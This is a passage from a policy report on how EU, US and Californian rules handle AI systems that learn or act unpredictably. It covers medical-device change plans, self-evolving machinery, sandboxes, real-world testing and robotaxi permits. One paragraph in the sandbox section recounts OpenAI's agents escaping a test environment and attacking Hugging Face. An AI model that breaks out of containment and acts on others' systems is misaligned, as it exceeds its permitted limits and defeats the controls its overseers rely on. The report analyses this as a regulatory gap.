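In November 2024, the European and German associations of notified bodies, Team-NB and IG-NB, published a joint position on learning devices, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*. It reports that manufacturers have found it difficult to prove legal conformity for devices that update their own models in use. Notified bodies therefore do not consider such devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer ensures that they operate safely within the scope of the original validation. Learning that changes performance beyond some threshold may require a new assessment, but the document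 gives no number for the threshold.

The document is a questionnaire for manufacturers and has no legal force, but the organisations behind it decide whether to issue certificates. They would reject the unrestricted alarm. They might certify the bounded alarm, since its maker can point to the tests that each update must pass, but the decision depends on the individual case and perhaps on which notified body the maker chooses.

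The questionnaire also asks whether the manufacturer has compared AI with other methods, and whether the clinical benefit outweighs the additional risks. This is a useful test, but comparing a learning device with a frozen version of itself is more informative. If retraining raises the share of sepsis cases caught from 82 to 83 percent, the gain may not justify the risk of an update that fails in eight hospitals at once.

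Team-NB and IG-NB left the AI Act out of the 2024 document and announced a comprehensive revision to cover it. In that revision, they will have to explain how the Act's exception for learning fits with the general refusal to certify devices that learn in use. The two are compatible if notified bodies accept a maker's limits on learning as part of the validated scope, but a maker would want to know whether they will before investing in such a product.

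### The American change plan

American law offers makers more certainty. Since December 2022, the FDA has had express power to approve a change plan together with the device. After approval, the maker can introduce changes that follow the plan without filing a new application. Under the agency's final guidance from December 2024, a plan for an AI device consists of a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

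The description must be specific enough for the maker to test each change. For the bounded alarm, the maker would state that only the weights will change, that they will change every three months, and that all eight hospitals will get the same version. The FDA also asks whether people or software will install the update. It accepts automatic updates in principle, as well as plans that give different hospitals different versions.

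The protocol contains most of the technical evidence:

- For the data, the maker explains where the records come from, how doctors label them and how it keeps test cases out of the training data.
- For the retraining, it states what triggers an update and which parts of the model may change.
- For the evaluation, it sets the measures, pass marks and statistical methods before it sees the results, and says what will happen if a version fails.
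- For the release, it describes how it will install the update, inform users, watch performance and restore the old version if necessary.

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the changed device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks, including bias, and considers how several changes might combine. Combined effects are important for a device that changes often. The alarm's fixed ceiling of 12 percent prevents small increases in the false-alarm rate from adding up beyond that level. If the limits instead allowed each update to raise the rate by one percentage point over the previous version, three years of quarterly updates could raise it from 10 to 22 percent without any update breaking the rule.

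Using the alarm for children would change its intended use, so the maker would generally need a new application rather than rely on the plan. If an update misses its pass mark, the maker may not install it under the plan. The unrestricted alarm cannot have a useful plan, because its maker could not describe the changes or say what performance to expect afterwards.

One likely reason most makers do without a plan is that they would have to pay for the evidence at the start, while a maker that rarely updates its product can file a new application when it needs to. For a device that changes every quarter, the plan would soon be cheaper.

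### Self-evolving machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation is stricter than the AI Act about who must assess a learning product. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need outside assessment. Most are familiar hazards, such as vehicle servicing lifts, but the list also includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*.

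Suppose a camera uses machine learning to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. If it falls into this category, a notified body must assess it even if its maker follows official standards, which is enough to avoid outside assessment for some other dangerous machines. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that the assessment is obligatory. When the learning system is part of a larger machine, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limits the assessment to that system and leaves out the rest of the machine. A certificate can last five years.

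*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023) also limits what such machines may do. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and space of movement. It must record data about its safety decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation.

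These limits permit some learning. The camera may learn to recognise workers in winter coats, but it may not learn from a lack of injuries to let the arm come closer to people. A maker could meet this rule by restricting updates so that they never shorten the stopping distance. If the maker allowed unrestricted retraining, it could not rule out a dangerous change.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

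The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and most machines that use machine learning will contain frozen models. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers them too. In its view, the danger comes from learned behaviour, whether or not the system is still learning, so a frozen neural network in a safety function would also need outside assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it would profit from this reading, but it is right about the danger. A camera that uses a frozen model can fail to recognise a person in an unusual posture, and its maker may not know why.

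The wording of the Regulation favours the narrower reading. In ordinary language, a model that cannot change no longer evolves. The Regulation also requires makers to assess hazards that may arise over a machine's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour, which suggests that the drafters had change after the sale in mind. But a category limited to machines that learn in use would be almost empty at present, and it would be odd to make that one of only six compulsory categories.

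The dispute may matter less for the camera than it seems. Devices that detect people near a machine are on another list in the Regulation, and their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply official standards that cover every relevant requirement. At the expert group's meeting in April 2026, participants worried that existing standards covered the AI requirements only partly. Until more complete standards appear, the maker of a frozen camera will probably need a notified body under either reading.

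IBF Solutions reported that the Commission planned to publish its official guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026, and one of the groups drafting it is working on AI. Most companies may follow the guide, but it will not bind the courts. A manufacturer that reads the term too narrowly risks selling a machine without a compulsory assessment, so a cautious one will consult a notified body before selling.

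### What the July amendment changed for machinery

Before July 2026, a machine with high-risk AI would have had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list to which the Act mostly does not apply. In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

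From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, the main rules on self-evolving behaviour will be the Regulation's own, which the amendment did not postpone. Manufacturers had asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements because the relevant standards were late, but in April the Commission did not expect to grant one.

The new requirements must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, so makers of learning machines will also have to control feedback loops. The amendment does not instruct the Commission to copy Article 43 and its exception for changes fixed in advance. Machinery law has its own definition of a substantial modification, which also depends on whether the maker foresaw or planned the change and whether the change creates or increases a risk. Planned learning that stays safe should therefore be allowed under both laws, but a robot maker cannot rely on the AI Act's exception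 to prove that it meets machinery law.

### Aviation expects learning to end before approval

Aircraft and cars also fall mainly under their own safety laws, and cars have separate rules for software updates. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. The Commission must therefore consider the duty to control feedback loops, but this does not create a right to sell an aircraft system that learns in flight.

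The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing more detailed rules. Its guidance of March 2024 covers machine-learning models that finish their training before approval and stay frozen in operation. It does not cover learning in operation. In its formal proposal of November 2025, which builds on that guidance, EASA also assumes that training comes before approval.

An aircraft part needs approval before anyone may use it, so the lack of an approval route for systems that learn in operation has the same effect as a ban, even though EASA has not declared such learning permanently unsafe. The maker of an engine warning system with a frozen model could apply under EASA's approach. If it later retrained the model on new flight data, it could submit the new version as a change to the approved design, and aircraft would fly with the old model until the change was approved.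 A system that retrained itself overnight between flights would have no route to approval.

This caution is easier to apply in aviation than in medicine. Engines of the same type behave much alike, and an airline can ground an aircraft if its warning system proves unreliable. But a hospital must keep treating patients even when they differ from last year's.

### Freezing a model can also do harm

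A frozen model does not adapt when the conditions around it change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm because it was giving too many false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the false alerts to the pandemic, which had changed the hospital's patients (*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Many people with COVID-19 have a fever and fast breathing, as sepsis patients do.

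Even if the alarm is frozen, the systems around it in the hospital can change. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one program estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and a second uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The maker of the first program improves its estimates for elderly patients through a pre-planned update. The second program now receives scores that mean something different from those used to validate it. If an elderly patient moves from high to low risk, the ward alarm becomes less sensitive for that patient, although nobody has changed the alarm and neither maker has made a substantial modification.

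This is a gap in rules that assess one product at a time. The maker of the ward alarm may not know that the other program has changed, and the hospital knows but may not understand why the change matters. Makers could close part of the gap by having their programs detect unusual inputs and by telling hospitals which other systems the programs depend on.

Freezing a system can do a lot of harm. Suppose that changes in patients and treatments reduce the share of sepsis cases the frozen alarm catches from 82 to 70 percent. In a hospital with 1,000 cases a year, the alarm will miss 120 more cases a year, or ten a month. If the maker needs six months to retrain the model and get a new certificate, the alarm will miss 60 more cases in that time. A bounded update could arrive within about three and a half months, including the two weeks of silent running, and reduce that number to 35.

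The case for adaptation supports frequent, tested updates rather than unrestricted retraining. A system retrained without restriction might adapt to a new disease within days, but it might equally learn from a faulty blood analyser or from its own successes, and the hospital would see too few cases to notice the problem quickly.

Even those can go wrong if the maker writes the limits badly. Suppose the installed alarm has fallen to 70 percent and the best retrained version reaches 78. The new version is better but misses the pass mark of 82 percent, so the worse alarm stays in use under the rule. Lowering the pass mark automatically would be dangerous, since the maker could then justify almost any decline by blaming changed conditions. A good plan would state in advance that if the installed version falls below the mark, the maker warns every hospital, doctors decide whether to keep using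 the alarm, and the regulator or notified body quickly reviews the better version.

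## What does the European Union allow to be tested before sale?

A maker needs test results to show that a system like the sepsis alarm meets its pass marks, and some of those results can come only from real patients, job applicants or drivers. The AI Act lets makers gather this evidence before sale and before any conformity assessment, either in a regulatory sandbox, where a public authority guides them, or outside one under an approved plan. Work that stays in the laboratory needs no permission under the Act.

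### Laboratory work is exempt

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which the legal database ETO AGORA reproduces, exempts research, testing and development until a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development* confirms that the exemption covers product development as well as scientific research. Other EU law still applies, so a developer that uses personal data must follow data protection law from the start.

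The exemption does not cover *real-world testing*. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the legal requirements. The maker of a hiring tool may try it on invented applications without telling anyone, but the testing rules apply once the tool sorts real job applicants.

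The boundary is less clear when a system runs on live data but nobody sees its output. Suppose the sepsis alarm, not yet on sale, reads every patient's measurements for a month but sends no alerts, so the nurses' treatment of patients doesn't change. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that such silent running may still count as real-world testing, because the system is doing the job it was built for, whereas purely technical checks may remain part of development. If silent running does count, the maker would need the consent of every patient on the ward. That would be unfortunate, because silent running is one of the safest ways to get realistic evidence, and makers would have less reason to start with it if it required the same paperwork as a test with live alerts.

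The exemption also ends if the company never sells the hiring tool but uses it to recruit its own staff, because that puts the tool into service.

### Testing outside a sandbox

Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk systems on real people at any time before sale, alone or together with a future customer. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, the purpose is to speed up development and sale. A test that meets every condition in the article does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, so the company needs no conformity assessment first. If the company breaks a condition, it may have put an unassessed system into service. The Act's outright bans also apply during testing.

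artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* begins with a *testing plan*. The company must describe the aims and methods of the test, where and on whom it will take place, how long it will last, and how the company will organise and monitor it. It submits this plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the test will happen.

The authority must approve both the plan and the test, but if it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved unless national law requires explicit approval. This prevents an understaffed office from holding up a small firm's application for a year, but it also means that a test on people can begin even if no official has read the plan. This is a serious weakness for unpredictable systems, because approval is the only step at which Article 60 requires an outsider to consider beforehand what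 might go wrong.

The company must then register the test in an EU database and obtain an identification number for it. Tests of systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. A company based outside the EU needs a legal representative there, and test data may leave the EU only with legal safeguards.

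A test may last only as long as its aims require, up to a maximum of six months. Article 60 lets the company extend the test by up to six more months without a second approval, if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why it needs the time. The six-month limit keeps firms from running a business and calling it a test, but it can also weaken the evidence. For example, testing a sepsis alarm from April to September would not show how it performs during the winter flu season.

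### What the people in a test must know

Participants must give informed consent before the test starts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, the company must tell them, briefly and clearly:

- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause them
- how it will work and how long they will take part
- that they may refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it
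- how they can ask for someone to reverse or ignore the system's decision
- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

The company must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. Participants who leave can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but leaving does not undo what the company has already done. The list mentions "possible inconvenience" but not possible harm. A careful company would describe the risks anyway, since it is hard to call consent informed otherwise. The rules on medical studies require more than this list does.

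The police may test a system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on those people, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. A police force that tested face recognition in a station could therefore count how often the system was right, but it could hardly arrest anyone because of a match.

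The company must give "appropriate" protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. The article does not specify what that involves, and it leaves out other kinds of vulnerability, such as a jobseeker's urgent need for work.

### Supervision and the power to stop

Both the company and any customer that takes part must oversee the test through qualified people with enough time, training and authority. They must also sign an agreement that divides the responsibilities between them.

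The most restrictive condition is that people must be able to reverse and disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. An employer can usually meet it, because a rejected applicant can still get an interview while the job is open. A hospital can meet it only partly. A nurse can ignore a false alarm, but if the system fails to raise a needed alarm, nobody can reverse that once the patient has collapsed, so the ward would have to continue all its ordinary checks during the test. A system that takes irreversible actions on its own cannot lawfully be tested under Article 60.

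During the test, the authority may demand information, inspect the system and make unannounced visits. The company must report serious incidents, which under the Act include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It must limit the danger immediately or, if it cannot, suspend the test until it can or end it. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system quickly, and must tell the authority about any suspension and the final results. Article 76 allows the authority to suspend or end a test or demand changes. The company remains liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

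The Act does not say how many people may take part in a test or how many errors are too many. It leaves these limits to the testing plan. A vague plan could comply with the article's wording and still let a bad system run for months.

### A hiring tool and 600 applicants

Suppose a company has built a tool that reads job applications and advises recruiters whom to interview. It proposes to test the tool from March to May on at most 600 applicants to a supermarket chain that is filling 60 jobs. If the company submits its plan on 20 January and the country accepts tacit approval, the test can start on time even if the authority never replies.

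A good plan might set these limits:

- **Participants.** Only adults who apply for shop and warehouse jobs may take part. Those who refuse go through the ordinary procedure with the same recruiters, and the chain compares how many from each group it interviews, to make sure that refusing did nobody any harm.
- **The model.** It stays frozen, so that all 600 applicants meet the same version.
- **The first 200 applicants.** The tool runs silently, and recruiters decide without seeing its advice.
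- **The other 400.** One recruiter reads each application together with the advice, and a second reads it without. If either wants to meet the applicant, the applicant gets an interview.
- **Reversal.** The chain keeps five of the 60 jobs open until two weeks after the test, so that someone it wrongly turned away can still be hired.

The stopping rules need as much care as the limits. The company would pause the test the same day if a recruiter rejected anyone without reading their application, or if something like a pregnancy appeared in the tool's stated reasons. The tool would not go on to the second stage if it had advised against more than one in five of the people the recruiters chose without its help. If they chose 50 of the first 200 applicants, it could have advised against at most ten of those 50.

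Another rule concerns bias. The company would pause the test if, after 300 applicants, half of them women, the tool's rates of recommending men and women differed by 10 percentage points or more. For example, if the tool recommended 45 of the 150 men (30 percent) and 27 of the 150 women (18 percent), the gap would be 12 points, and the test would stop while the company looked for the cause. If recruiters who had not seen the tool's recommendations chose men and women about equally often, the tool would probably be at fault.

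This rule will sometimes stop a fair tool or pass a biased one. If the tool recommends about a quarter of applicants and treats men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap of 10 points about one time in 20. A tool that really favoured men by 8 points would pass the check nearly two times in three. Pausing at 6 points would catch more biased tools, but it would also stop many fair ones. The authority should ask for this calculation before it approves the plan, because a limit that looks strict may catch few biased tools.

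If the company repairs the tool, the earlier results no longer show how the current version behaves. The plan should therefore restart the count after each repair, still within the 600, and end the test permanently if the same fault comes back.

An applicant who lost a job because of the tool would get little help from the Product Liability Directive, which does not cover that kind of loss. She would probably have to rely on discrimination law. Even a flawless test would not entitle the company to sell the tool, because it would still have to complete a conformity assessment once the high-risk duties apply.

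### Supervised sandboxes

In a sandbox, the authority helps design the work and supervises it. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company and the authority agree on a *sandbox plan*, which sets out the aims, conditions, methods and timetable. Officials then explain what the law requires and help identify risks while the company trains and tests its system. This may include real-world testing, in which case the sandbox plan must contain the testing plan that Article 60 requires.

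A stay in a sandbox has no fixed time limit. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, its length depends on the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. The authority can also waive the six-month limit on real-world tests inside a sandbox. It must decide on applications within three months. Small companies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that the Commission's draft rules would let authorities recover costs from larger firms.

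Article 59 also lets a company in a sandbox reuse personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose, if it is developing a system for a substantial public interest such as health, transport or energy. The company must need the data to meet the high-risk requirements, and anonymous or artificial data must not be enough. The work must also not lead to decisions that affect the people the data describe. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls this last condition particularly challenging. A hospital could reuse old patient records to improve the sepsis alarm, but it could not use that permission to change the treatment of the same patients. The supermarket's hiring tool would probably not qualify, because filling shop jobs is not a substantial public interest.

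At the end, the authority writes an *exit report* on the company's activities and their results. On request, it also certifies the activities the company completed successfully. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up their own checks to a reasonable extent. The documents are useful evidence, but they do not license the company to sell its system. The exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on the authority's annual reports, and the authority only has to publish abstracts of those. A company whose test went badly has a reason to refuse publication, and another company may then expose other people to the same mistakes.

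If the authority finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, it can temporarily or permanently stop the testing or the company's participation.

### Is relief from fines worth much?

A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties. This is sensible, since a regulator can waive its own fines but should not waive an injured person's claim to compensation.

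Legal scholars have questioned whether a sandbox's protection from fines helps companies much. Most of the Act's duties begin when a company sells a system or puts it into service, which happens after the sandbox. A company that tests its tool on invented applications in a laboratory has almost no duties under the Act to break, so on this view it gains almost nothing from the protection and benefits mainly from talking with the regulator.

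The objection is strongest for laboratory work. A real-world test does bring duties, such as obtaining consent and reporting incidents, and a company might break one by following mistaken advice from the authority. The relief also covers other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the sandbox and gave guidance. This could matter a lot for data protection law, which applies as soon as a company handles personal data. But the AI Act provides that it does not affect data protection law, so it is doubtful that the Act can stop a data protection authority from fining the company. A company would be wise to get that authority to agree to the plan beforehand.

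### What changed in July 2026

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also opened real-world testing to more products. Article 60 used to cover only systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools. It now also covers AI in products listed in the first part of the Act's product list, which includes medical devices, toys and lifts. Existing rules on testing such products still apply, so the maker of the sepsis alarm must also follow the law on clinical studies.

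Cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery are on the second part of the list, which the Act mostly leaves to other safety laws. The amendment added an article for these products. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems* lets each member state create its own framework for real-world tests if it notifies the Commission first. The company and the authority must agree on a plan, and the authority's silence does not count as agreement. Most of the Article 60 conditions also apply, including consent, qualified oversight and the time limit.

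The condition that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions does not carry over, understandably, since nobody can reverse a car's braking after the fact. As a result, the most dangerous machines can be tested without one of the main safeguards for job applicants. The Act requires national frameworks to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and the safety laws for each product still apply, but each country has to work out what should replace the missing condition.

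| | Sandbox | Real-world test under Article 60 | National framework under Article 60a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Innovative AI systems that the authority admits | High-risk uses, and products such as medical devices | Products such as cars, aircraft and machinery |
| Agreement by the authority | Always | Required, but silence for 30 days may count | Always |
| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, plus up to six more | Six months, plus up to six more |
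| Decisions must be reversible | In real-world tests | Yes | Not under the Act |
| Relief from fines | Yes, if the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No | No |
| Liability for damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, open a sandbox for the whole EU. It would take systems that the AI Office supervises and give smaller companies priority. According to a Council of the EU document on the Commission's original proposal, these include many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The same document describes the sandbox as expected from 2028, but the final law does not require the AI Office to set one up.

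Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the new testing provisions start to apply. The high-risk duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so for more than a year the AI Act requires more of a company that tests its tool first than of one that goes straight to sale. A company that wants to test its tool on 600 people needs a plan, approval and consent under the Act, while a company that sells its tool to every supermarket in Europe does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Data protection and equality law apply to both.

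### Few sandboxes are open

Each member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. The amendment moved this deadline to 2 August 2027, and most countries needed the extra year. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in August 2025 only Spain had one in operation, five countries were setting one up, and 16 had not announced any plans.

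Spain started its pilot in 2022, before the AI Act was law, and limited it to high-risk systems. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 of them, and in December of that year the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. These guidelines help companies that were not among the 12, but they are not evidence that the 12 systems work safely.

Germany first simulated an AI regulatory sandbox. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, the agency ran the simulation from May 2025 with the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner. They worked through two medical systems and published their final report in March 2026, along with a guide to the high-risk requirements for medical devices. The EU-funded project EUSAiR offered pilots for up to 90 systems between October 2025 and June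 2026, in real or simulated settings.

Countries have had to prepare without final common rules. The Commission must adopt implementing acts on who may join a sandbox, how it works and how participants leave. It published a draft in December 2025 and, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, accepted comments until 13 January 2026. It had not adopted the rules when Marcelin wrote in April. Since the July amendment, the rules must also cover how data protection authorities take part.

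The delay matters because companies can choose where to apply, and Marcelin warns that they may pick the least strict sandbox. Article 58 makes this more tempting, since participation in one country must have the same legal effects everywhere in the EU. A generous exit report from one authority could then help a product reach hospitals in 26 other countries sooner. Common rules would help only if they set a minimum standard for the tests as well as the application forms.

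On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on a Council recommendation setting common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, including those outside AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the recommendation encourages member states to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and confidential information, and to plan how a product will reach the market after a test. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and for guidance on collecting and evaluating the results. The recommendation is not binding, but member states should apply it as soon as possible.

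Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, considers the Commission's September proposal for this recommendation a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, while granting that it looked like a modest exercise in coordination. That may be right for energy or transport firms whose national rules differ. The proposal changes less for AI, because a recommendation cannot add to the exemptions in the AI Act or oblige a country to open its sandbox sooner.

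EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the Act's room for perpetual experiment makes its rules less stable. The postponed deadlines support this. But rules that nobody could revise would suit unpredictable systems even worse. The problem so far is that lawmakers amended the rules when very few sandboxes had produced anything to learn from.

### Which uncontrolled systems do these rules reach?

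The testing rules work best for a frozen model that may behave in ways its maker did not foresee. A test exposes a small number of real people to the model, someone can overrule its output, and the company must respond if it causes harm. These safeguards apply only to high-risk systems and to systems that an authority admits to a sandbox.

They are less suited to systems that learn after release. Articles 57 to 61 do not forbid a system to learn during a test, but testing a model that changes every night produces only one day's evidence about each version. A company could sensibly test the learning procedure instead. In six months, the sepsis alarm that updates every three months could complete one cycle of retraining, checking and replacement, and perhaps begin a second. This would show whether the safeguards work, but would reveal little about what the alarm will have learned after five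 years. An authority that approves such a test should require the company to keep a copy of every version, because otherwise nobody will be able to find out later which one made a mistake.

Sandboxes and Article 60 cover almost none of the development that no outsider can inspect or stop. Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, and Article 60 gives inspectors powers over the test a company proposes, but not over the years of laboratory work before it. A secretive developer can avoid both by experimenting only in its own laboratory until it sells the system.

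General-purpose models fit these rules badly because sandboxes and real-world tests are for AI *systems*, meaning finished applications, and Article 60 covers only high-risk ones. A developer could test a chatbot in a sandbox, but that would test the underlying model only in that one application, and thousands of other companies may build on the same model. Testing for an "intended purpose" also makes little sense for a model that people use to write poems, find software flaws and ask about their symptoms. A developer who offered an early version to a million volunteers for free would still be placing it on the market, because free supply in the course of business also counts.

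The EU-level sandbox could help with applications built on such models, if the AI Office opens it. It would not have prevented an accident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If a European laboratory ran the same evaluation, Article 2(8) would exempt it as testing before sale for as long as the agents stayed inside the test environment. Once they got out, they would be acting on other people's computers without the plan, consent or means of reversal that Article 60 requires. Those conditions are based on the assumption that the tester controls when a system gets access to the outside world. Whether the tester has that control over the most capable agents is one of the things a test has to establish.

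## How do limited permits for self-driving vehicles work?

A company can keep a car off public roads far more easily than it can keep a capable software agent off the internet. Regulators have used this to let self-driving vehicles into traffic in stages, with a separate permit for each. California has one of the oldest such schemes. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has had rules for tests with a safety driver since September 2014. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the DMV later added rules for driverless testing and public use. The DMV rewrote the rules for all three in April 2026.

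### California's three permits

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to run driverless taxis in San Jose must first test the cars under controlled conditions that match the intended streets as closely as practicable. It must prove that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. It must also submit a description of its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

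Under the first permit, a trained employee or contractor sits in the driver's seat and can take over at once. This person must not have caused an injury in a crash in the past three years or been convicted of drink-driving in the past ten. Members of the public may ride, but only for free.

The company can apply for the second permit, for driverless testing, after its cars have driven themselves 50,000 miles with a safety driver on board. These miles must cover the whole *operational design domain*, the conditions the system is built for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The company must have remote staff who answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, and a plan for stopping the car safely if the system fails. If firefighters close off an area, the company has two minutes to order its fleet to stay out or leave. The city receives written notice of the roads, dates and hours, but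 the company doesn't need consent from the city or other people on the road.

The third permit allows commercial deployment. According to California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must test for another 50,000 miles without a safety driver and submit its crash and braking data along with the safety case. The department approves the application if the evidence convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. A robotaxi company must also meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules did not change, according to Inside Global Tech.

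| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier road tests | None | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 50,000 miles without one |
| Where and when | Conditions the company has first simulated | Roads, days and hours the company has declared | Areas, road types and hours on the permit |
| Paying passengers | No | No | Yes, if the Utilities Commission agrees |
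| Proof of ability to pay | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million, set by statute |
| Duration | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | No expiry date |
| Reports include | Crashes, and monthly data on miles, system failures and hard braking | Crashes, and monthly data on miles, stranded cars and hard braking | Safety defects |
| Notice before an ordinary suspension | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |

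Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would meet the 50,000-mile requirement in 25 days. That is far too few miles to estimate how often the cars would kill someone. The requirement mainly helps expose frequent faults while someone can still take the wheel.

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, of which up to 400,000 may come from other states. In August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak received the first California permits to test self-driving heavy trucks. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the permits came days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed.

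### When the department can take a permit away

The department may suspend, revoke or restrict a permit if the company breaks the rules, loses its insurance, fails to answer questions or creates an unreasonable risk. A company that tests driverless cars outside their declared domain can also lose its permit.

Normally the company gets notice first, but the department can act at once against an *imminent hazard*, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. A company with a deployment permit can also lose it immediately for misrepresenting safety information. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force while it waits. To get the permit back, it must convince the department that it has dealt with the fault.

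*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) also announced milder sanctions. The department can now reduce the size of a company's fleet, bar it from driving in certain areas, on certain types of road or in certain weather, or order the company to put safety drivers back in the cars. The state will separately fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

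### How Cruise lost its permits

The best-known withdrawal concerns Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

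On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car therefore started moving again and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

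Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that it had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to play the full video and rely on it to show officials what had happened. Poor internet connections had probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing it clearly. But the staff knew about the dragging and did not point it out. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Even on this more generous account, the department did not learn the most important fact about the accident from the company that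 held the permit.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It soon stopped driverless service across the United States and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff.

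The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never resumed carrying passengers without a driver.

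### How Waymo lost the freeways

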